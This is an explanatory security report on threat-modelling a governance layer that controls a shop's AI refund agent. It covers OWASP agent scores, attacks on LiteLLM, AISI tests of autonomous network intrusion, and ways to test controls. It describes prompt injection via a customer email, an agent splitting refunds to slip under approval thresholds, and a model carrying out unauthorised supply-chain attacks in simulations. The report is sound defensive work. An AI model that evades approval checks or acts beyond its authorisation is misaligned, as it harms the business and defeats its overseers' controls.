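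OpenAI wrote these terms for agents, but they are even more useful for the layer. An intruder who controls the tool proxy can refund as much as the payment key permits, because the layer's own checks no longer count as independent. Only limits enforced by the payment provider remain. If the provider refuses to refund more than $10,000 a day with that key, the maximum completed effect falls from the whole account to $10,000 a day. This assessment is a good way to find places where one break-in would be enough to ruin the company, but it can't set priorities alone because it doesn't measure likelihood.

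### The OWASP score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, is developing a score that adds the properties of an agent to CVSS. In version 0.8, OWASP calculates it in two steps:

*U* = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

Score = (*B* + *U*) × *M*

- *B* is the flaw's CVSS score.
- *F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification.
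- *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known.
- *M* is 1 with weak or no defences, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

The LiteLLM flaw, for example, has a score of 8.8. The support agent gets 1 for autonomy, because it pays small refunds without a person involved, and 1 for natural language, because customers' words affect which tools it uses. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other factors, so *F* is 4.5. Attackers have used the flaw, so *T* is 1. The uplift *U* is 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54, which raises the score to 9.3 (critical). With strong defences, the score would be 6.3 (medium).

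The formula suits flaws that an attacker exploits through the agent better than flaws in the layer itself. If the shop gives its agent long-term memory, *F* rises to 5 and the score to 9.4, although a stranger with an invented token does not use the agent. The defence factor is also crude, because even a control that stops an attack completely lowers the score by only a third. OWASP calls that value provisional and argues that no control can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour.

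The new score is also hard to use in practice because almost everything scores high. OWASP scores ten examples without any reduction for defences. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low, but under the new score, seven are critical and three high. OWASP tells users to ignore differences within a band, so they can only sort the ten examples into two groups.

In the lowest-scoring example, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goals. Its CVSS score is 2.1, and its new score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the uplift over CVSS, restricting the agent will help more than patching the flaw.

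An OWASP score should include its version because the formula has changed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent factors. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3. Before considering defences, version 0.8 can only add to the CVSS score, so the same threat would score at least 8.9. If the threat's agent factors add up to 4, which fits the published result, it would score 9.3.

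### Which surfaces did attackers use in 2026?

Attackers exploited three flaws in the LiteLLM gateway in 2026 and published two poisoned releases of it. These five attacks can be compared with ATM-1's ratings:

| Surface | ATM-1's rating | Attacks on LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Request ingress | HIGH | SQL injection, invented tokens |
| Identity and credential store | CRITICAL | SQL injection |
| Capability registry | CRITICAL | Commands run through the test function |
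| CI/CD pipeline | CRITICAL | Poisoned releases in March and October |
| Policy management plane, engine logic | CRITICAL | None of the five |
| Tool proxy, audit store | HIGH | None of the five |
| Federation | MEDIUM | None of the five |

The risk column looks reasonable, since three of the four surfaces that attackers used are rated CRITICAL. The access column looks worse, because AEGIS labels the credential store, the registry and the pipeline "internal" even though attackers reached all three from outside. The SQL injection went through the ingress directly to the database of keys, so the ingress deserves a higher rating wherever a single flaw in it exposes a CRITICAL surface.

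The empty rows are much weaker evidence. Even if 45% of all attacks on gateways targeted the audit store, five attacks picked at random would all miss it about one time in 20, because 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. These five also weren't random. They all hit one widely used product, which attracts both attackers and researchers, and Wiz's honeypots could record only attacks on the software they imitated. LiteLLM is mainly a gateway to models and tools, so thieves had more reason to take its keys than to edit its policies. A careful intruder who alters policies or audit records may also never be recorded.

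The shop can use these incidents to raise its estimates for the surfaces that attackers used, but it shouldn't lower its estimate for a surface just because that surface is missing from the list.

### How cheap AI attacks change likelihood

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that weakens many companies' argument that an attack on their internal systems is unlikely because breaking in takes skilled people days or weeks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had made a threat model, reviewed its security and planted no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

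Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. An equally fast attack on the shop that began at 10 p.m. would be over by 3:18 a.m., before anyone came to work.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show what a customer can do with the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The models also still struggle with harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

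The cost of an attack matters most for a small company. If a thief could take $30,000 from a small shop, a break-in that costs $20,000 in skilled labour pays only if it succeeds at least two times in three. If the break-in costs $200, one success in 150 attempts is enough. A shop that was once too small to bother with becomes worth attacking, even if the chance of success stays low. The possible loss is the same, but a rise in likelihood from 3% to 6% is enough to move a catastrophic event from HIGH to CRITICAL.

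Safeguards may not keep such attacks rare for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easy to remove. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten. If that gap holds, criminals could have models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the closed models' most recent jumps.

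Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. In early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). During security evaluations over the summer, AI models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

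The shop should therefore raise its likelihood estimates for some risks more than others. An attack through a forgotten copy of the payment key, a default password or an unpatched gateway is now much more likely, because software can search for these weaknesses continuously and with little effort. A supervisor is about as likely as before to approve refunds for friends.

The company's own agents may need a higher estimate too. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This matters much more for a coding agent that can change the layer's pipeline than for a support agent with three tools.

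NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the change as affecting every organisation's risk assessment. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advises exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. AEGIS's one-month deadline for high-severity vectors now looks far too long for anything an outsider can reach.

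### Who may accept the remaining risk?

Some risk remains after the shop has chosen its controls, and someone has to decide whether to live with it. AEGIS ties that authority to the rating:

| Remaining risk | What acceptance requires | Who approves | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | An entry in the threat model | Security lead | Yearly |
| MEDIUM | A signed statement | Chief information security officer (CISO) | Yearly |
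| HIGH | A statement and documented compensating controls | CISO and governance board | Quarterly |
| CRITICAL | Acceptance at board level | Board of directors | Monthly |

AEGIS lists seven risks that ATM-1 can't remove. It rates a malicious insider as CRITICAL. Unknown flaws in the engine, weakened cryptographic libraries and the failure of all controls at once are HIGH. Timing attacks, rules that don't do what their author intended and the loss of the whole audit store are MEDIUM. AEGIS calls the overall risk "acceptable" for companies with a security programme and a plan for incidents. But under its rules, a company's directors, not a vendor, have to accept the insider risk and review it every month.

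The failure of all controls at once deserves more suspicion than the others. AEGIS considers it improbable because the controls are independent. Four independent controls that each had a 5% chance of failing in a year would all fail in the same year about once in 160,000 years. But a poisoned release can disable the policy check, the signatures and the logging in one step. If it can disable all four controls, the chance of losing them together is at least the chance of such a release, which the shop put at 10%. AEGIS accepts this risk only if the controls are independent, so a company whose controls all run in the same program shouldn't accept it on those terms.

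Mistakes in the ratings also change who decides. Replay is rated low, so it is left to the security lead and a yearly review, but that rating depends on a nonce check that any update could break. If an engineer enters "low" instead of "medium" for the likelihood of a catastrophic event, a CRITICAL risk becomes a HIGH one, and the directors may never hear of it. Someone who doesn't run the layer should check these estimates.

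In a small shop, the owner may be both the whole board and the only administrator, and would then be accepting the risk of their own misconduct. An outside accountant can at least show that risk to the shop's partners or lenders by comparing the refunds with the payment provider's list.

Each acceptance should also list the facts it depends on. If the shop's owner accepts a HIGH risk because the management plane is internal, that acceptance should end the day someone puts the login page on the internet, even if the next quarterly review is two months away.

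## How can one tell whether the threat model matches the running system?

A threat model can fail in two ways. It may omit a threat, such as a stranger buying the domain of a bankrupt tool maker. It may also list a control that is absent or switched off, as when AGT's dashboard shows "governed" for an agent whose policies never loaded. The second failure is easier to find because the model lists the controls to check.

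### ATM-1's five tests on the refund agent

AEGIS requires at least five tests for ATM-1. The shop can run them on a copy of its layer, with a test account at the payment provider so that no real money moves.

| What AEGIS tests | Check at the shop | Expected result | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | Call the provider from the support agent's machine with a working test key | The network blocks the connection | That every other machine and route is blocked |
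| Unsigned policies | Load an unsigned policy with a $10,000 limit | The engine rejects it | That the signed policy contains the right limit |
| Expired or reused tokens | Send a refund request with an expired token, then resend a recorded $80 request | The layer denies both | That it would stop a thief with a token that is still valid |
| Altered logs | Change $90 to $20 in an old audit record | Verification fails | That it would reveal a missing newest record, or a refund that nobody logged |
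| Coordinated low-risk actions | Have three agents pay one customer fifty refunds of $99 | The layer sends the refunds to a supervisor well before the fiftieth | That it would catch a slower thief, or one with fifty accounts |

A test of the network rules can pass for the wrong reason. If the tester calls the payment provider with an invalid key, the provider refuses the call even when the rules are missing. The tester should therefore first confirm that the same key works from the tool proxy.

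A replay test can also miss the check it is meant to test. AEGIS accepts messages whose timestamps are within 60 seconds of the current time, so a tester who resends a request after five minutes learns only that the timestamp check works. Resending it after ten seconds tests the nonce check. The phrase "reused tokens" is misleading because an agent normally uses the same token for many requests, so the tester has to repeat the nonce.

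AEGIS also expects the layer to reject a message if any field has changed. In its sample message, however, the authentication code covers the body and the nonce but not the separate timestamp field. If a developer copied this formula, an attacker could record an $80 request, wait until the layer no longer stored the nonce, and resend the request with a new timestamp. A tester who changed only the amount would get the expected refusal and miss the flaw, so the test should change each field in turn.

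For coordinated actions, the size of the test matters. One of AEGIS's sample rules raises an alarm when an agent's hourly requests exceed ten times their usual number. If the support agent normally makes 60 requests an hour, a test with 1,000 requests triggers the alarm, but a thief who adds fifty refunds goes unnoticed. It would be better to base the test on a loss the shop wants to prevent. If that loss is $1,000, the test should consist of eleven refunds of $99.

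AEGIS requires the layer to count bypass attempts, failed signatures, failed identity checks, audit mismatches and escalations for coordinated behaviour. So each test should produce the right decision and increase the matching counter. If the layer refuses an unsigned policy but the counter stays at zero, the shop is protected but its staff won't know that someone is attacking it.

None of the five tests covers prompt injection, although it is one of ATM-1's six priority scenarios. AEGIS argues that the policy check applies regardless of what text influenced the agent. The shop should test this too, by sending a customer email with a hidden request for a $5,000 refund and checking what reaches the supervisor.

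AEGIS schedules a quarterly review to confirm that the controls still work, so a control that breaks the day after a review could stay broken for three months. The five tests can run automatically, so the shop could repeat them every night and before every release.

### Comparing claims with code

Reading the code can reveal that a control doesn't exist, whereas tests only show how a control behaves in the cases somebody tried. On 23 May 2026, Cullis compared every claim in its component analyses with its code. It marked the claims that were only partly true and published a table of 16 open items.

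Some of these, such as protection against quantum computers, are improvements that no reader would have assumed were finished. Others are easy to mistake for working controls. Cullis's software has a field for limiting how often an agent may call a particular tool, but the policy engine doesn't enforce it, so an operator who set it to five refunds an hour would get no such limit. Cullis also defined a step where a second administrator approves changes to connections with other organisations, but no code in its public repository requests that approval. Cullis stops compiling a policy after 10 seconds but sets no time limit for evaluating one.

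More vendors should copy this practice. Its main limit is that Cullis did the checking itself. Developers who check their own work can confirm that the code does what they intended but miss mistakes in what they intended. For example, Cullis's hash chain exists as described, but Cullis overstates what the chain can detect. Cullis plans to hire outside testers to try to break in (a penetration test) once a paying customer funds it.

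The comparison also describes the code as of May, and any later change could make a claim false. A vendor could write an automated test for each claim and refuse to release a version that fails any of these tests.

### Using past flaws to find omissions

Neither method helps much in finding threats that nobody listed. Past flaws are more useful because they show what the threat model should have covered.

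Apache Magpie tested its draft threat model on about 40 past issues before publishing it. The project uses the model to decide which security reports to accept, so it classified the issues as if they were new reports. Three parts of the draft would have led the project to dismiss flaws that it had fixed. For example, the draft treated development tools as unsupported, which would have excluded a flaw that let a test program follow links to files outside its sandbox.

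After the maintainers narrowed these exclusions, the model no longer excluded any of the fixed flaws. This result is weak evidence because the maintainers had revised the draft to fit the same issues. A final check against issues held back from the revision would have been more informative.

The shop could use the five attacks on LiteLLM in the same way. For instance, its threat model might list "two engineers approve every release" as a control. The October attack shows that the model also needs an entry for a single attacker who holds both engineers' tokens.

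### An audit of OpenClaw's source code

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used past flaws on a larger scale and excluded some of them. They studied OpenClaw, the agent framework from *Agents of Chaos*. OpenClaw isn't a governance layer, but it has some of the same parts, including permission checks and code that passes calls to tools.

The researchers began with a diagram of OpenClaw's data flows and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools, and where it contacts outside systems. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker controls, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. They then applied STRIDE and arrived at five categories of flaw:

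| STRIDE threat | Category in the audit |
|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling |
| Tampering | Running tools and skills |
| Elevation of privilege | Permissions and isolation |
| Information disclosure | Network communication and logs |
| Spoofing | Authentication and authorization |

Tampering appears twice because hostile text can enter the prompt or affect a command, and a check in one place doesn't protect the other.

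Zhang and colleagues left out denial of service because resources usually run out only while a system is running, which a source code audit can't observe. They still included flaws visible in the code, such as a missing size limit. They left out repudiation because they considered audit log integrity a separate concern. Both choices suit their method, but an analyst who used the five categories as a checklist for the shop's layer would miss most request floods and nearly everything that can go wrong with the audit store.

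OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and 446 of them had code that could be analysed. Researchers wrote rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on the 229 advisories from before April, and tested them on the 217 later ones. With its general rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws, and the new rules raised this to 66.8%. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

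These percentages are generous, because any alarm in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection, even if the alarm was about something else. Adding the new rules also increased the number of CodeQL alarms on OpenClaw's code from June, from 216 with the general rules alone to 3,756, although about a fifth of the general queries didn't finish. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more chances to flag the right file.

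OpenClaw's own advisories and fixes confirmed the past flaws. For the June code, one reviewer checked 50 alarms and judged six (12%) correct, meaning that the code matched the pattern described by the rule. The reviewer didn't have to show that an attacker could exploit it. All six came from narrowly written rules, while the rules that raised the most alarms had no correct ones in the sample. A small team should probably start with the narrow rules.

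The scanners did worst on incomplete block lists. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of these flaws and CodeQL 50%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a list with a missing entry looks the same as a correct one. The shop's policy has this problem if it limits `issue_refund` but not `refund_order`. Only someone who knows what both tools do can see that a rule is missing.

### Outside testers

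Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' assumptions. A red-team analysis by Periculo led to Microsoft's list of four ways AGT can run without effective rules. AI models broke into AISI's Zero Energy network even though its designers had a threat model.

AEGIS calls for an independent audit and a penetration test every year. But ATM-1, as published in March 2026, still listed adversarial simulation as future work.

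The shop could give its testers the support agent's credential but withhold the threat model at first. If they get in by a route the model lists, a control is missing, switched off or too weak. If the route isn't listed, the model is incomplete. The testers can then read the model and try again, since a real attacker may have read it too.

A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the testers may have run out of time or attacked a copy with stricter settings than the real system. The shop should record what they tried and for how long, so that nobody later takes a lack of findings to mean that the system has no flaws.

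### Arguments and formal proofs

A formal proof can cover every case in a precise description of a system, including combinations that no tester would think of. Published designs for governance layers seldom go that far. Tallam makes four central claims about the five-plane architecture:

- No enforcement point authorizes an action on its own, without the central decision.
- The layer can intervene at all seven stages of an agent's work, from planning to logging.
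- A chain of agents never has more authority than every link in it allows.
- The surviving records are enough to set reliable limits on what the agents may have done.

Tallam describes these claims as "argued structurally, not formally proved". Software tests support the claim about authority, with all 5,000 random chains of delegation giving the correct result. Tallam calls this property-based testing and distinguishes it from verification. The error rate for similar random chains is therefore probably below 0.06%, but an attacker will look for the rare chain that fails.

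One of Tallam's examples shows why the difference matters. A support agent tries to avoid the approval threshold by splitting a large refund into several small credits. Tallam argues that this fails because approval depends on the power to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. The argument holds if every payout needs approval, but then even a $60 refund has to wait for a supervisor. If the threshold still applies to each payout separately, fifty credits of $99 get through. A formal proof would have forced Tallam to choose between these rules or apply the threshold to the total. Tallam doesn't report running this attack through the software.

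In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) used TLA+, a formal language, to describe a system that prevents a language model from generating forbidden actions. A program called a model checker then examined every state the description could reach, with policy updates and network failures occurring in any order. It found 324 distinct states, and the system permitted no invalid action in any of them.

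The description covered only one agent, three possible actions and at most five policy versions. Sharma acknowledges that it leaves out several agents acting at once and realistic conflicts between policy updates. The proof also assumes that the policy matches its author's intent. A similar proof for the shop could show that a $240 refund is never wrongly allowed during a policy update, but it wouldn't cover three agents that each pay the same thief $495.

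The proof also does not guarantee that the policy is up to date. Sharma gives the example of a hospital system that makes 500,000 recommendations an hour and refreshes its policy every 60 seconds. Sharma calculates that up to about 8,194 recommendations could follow an outdated policy before the next refresh.

The shop's $100 rule is simple enough to check completely without a proof. A tester could send a copy of the engine a million refunds, one for each amount from one cent to $10,000. At AGT's published speed of under 0.1 milliseconds per decision, this would take less than two minutes. The test would settle the question for single refunds in that version of the engine. It wouldn't work for sequences, because even two refunds in a row have a trillion combinations. A proof is more useful for sequences and for the step that stops two copies of the proxy from using the same approval. The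 shop needs outside testers to look for forgotten keys and exposed login pages, because a formal description would probably leave those out.

### When to reopen the threat model

Even an accurate model becomes wrong when the system changes. OWASP SAMM, a framework for assessing how well an organisation secures its software, recommends defining in advance what triggers an update. At the shop, at least these changes should:

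| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The support agent gets a tool for saving email templates | Which rules cover it, and what it makes possible together with the agent's other tools |
| A new protocol version | The July revision of MCP lets gateways route calls by a header | Whether the layer refuses a call whose header names `read_order` and whose body names `issue_refund` |
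| An interface on another network | The administrators' login page moves to the internet | Who can reach it, its likelihood rating, and every risk accepted because it was internal |
| A more capable agent | The shop replaces the model behind its support agent | Any harm that only the old agent's refusal or lack of skill prevented |
| An exploited flaw in a dependency | Attackers use a flaw in the gateway's web library | Whether the shop runs an affected version, and whether the model covers that kind of attack |

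Apache Magpie's maintainers also revise the threat model when a security report fits none of its categories, or when someone has closed a report by relying on an unconfirmed claim. The second trigger is useful because maintainers could otherwise keep using a wrong assumption in the model to dismiss evidence against it.

The shop shouldn't wait for official confirmation that attackers are using a flaw in a dependency before reopening its threat model. CISA listed LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw 12 days after the first known attack. If outsiders can reach the affected component, the flaw's publication should be enough reason to reopen the model.

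Some of these changes happen without anyone at the shop deciding on them. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, or a tool's maker may add a function. The shop can record the tools, software versions, model version and reachable addresses that its threat model assumes, then compare this list with the running system every night. A computer outside the shop's network should also try to open the administrators' login page. If it succeeds and the threat model still lists the page as internal, the shop should close the page to the internet before revising the threat model.
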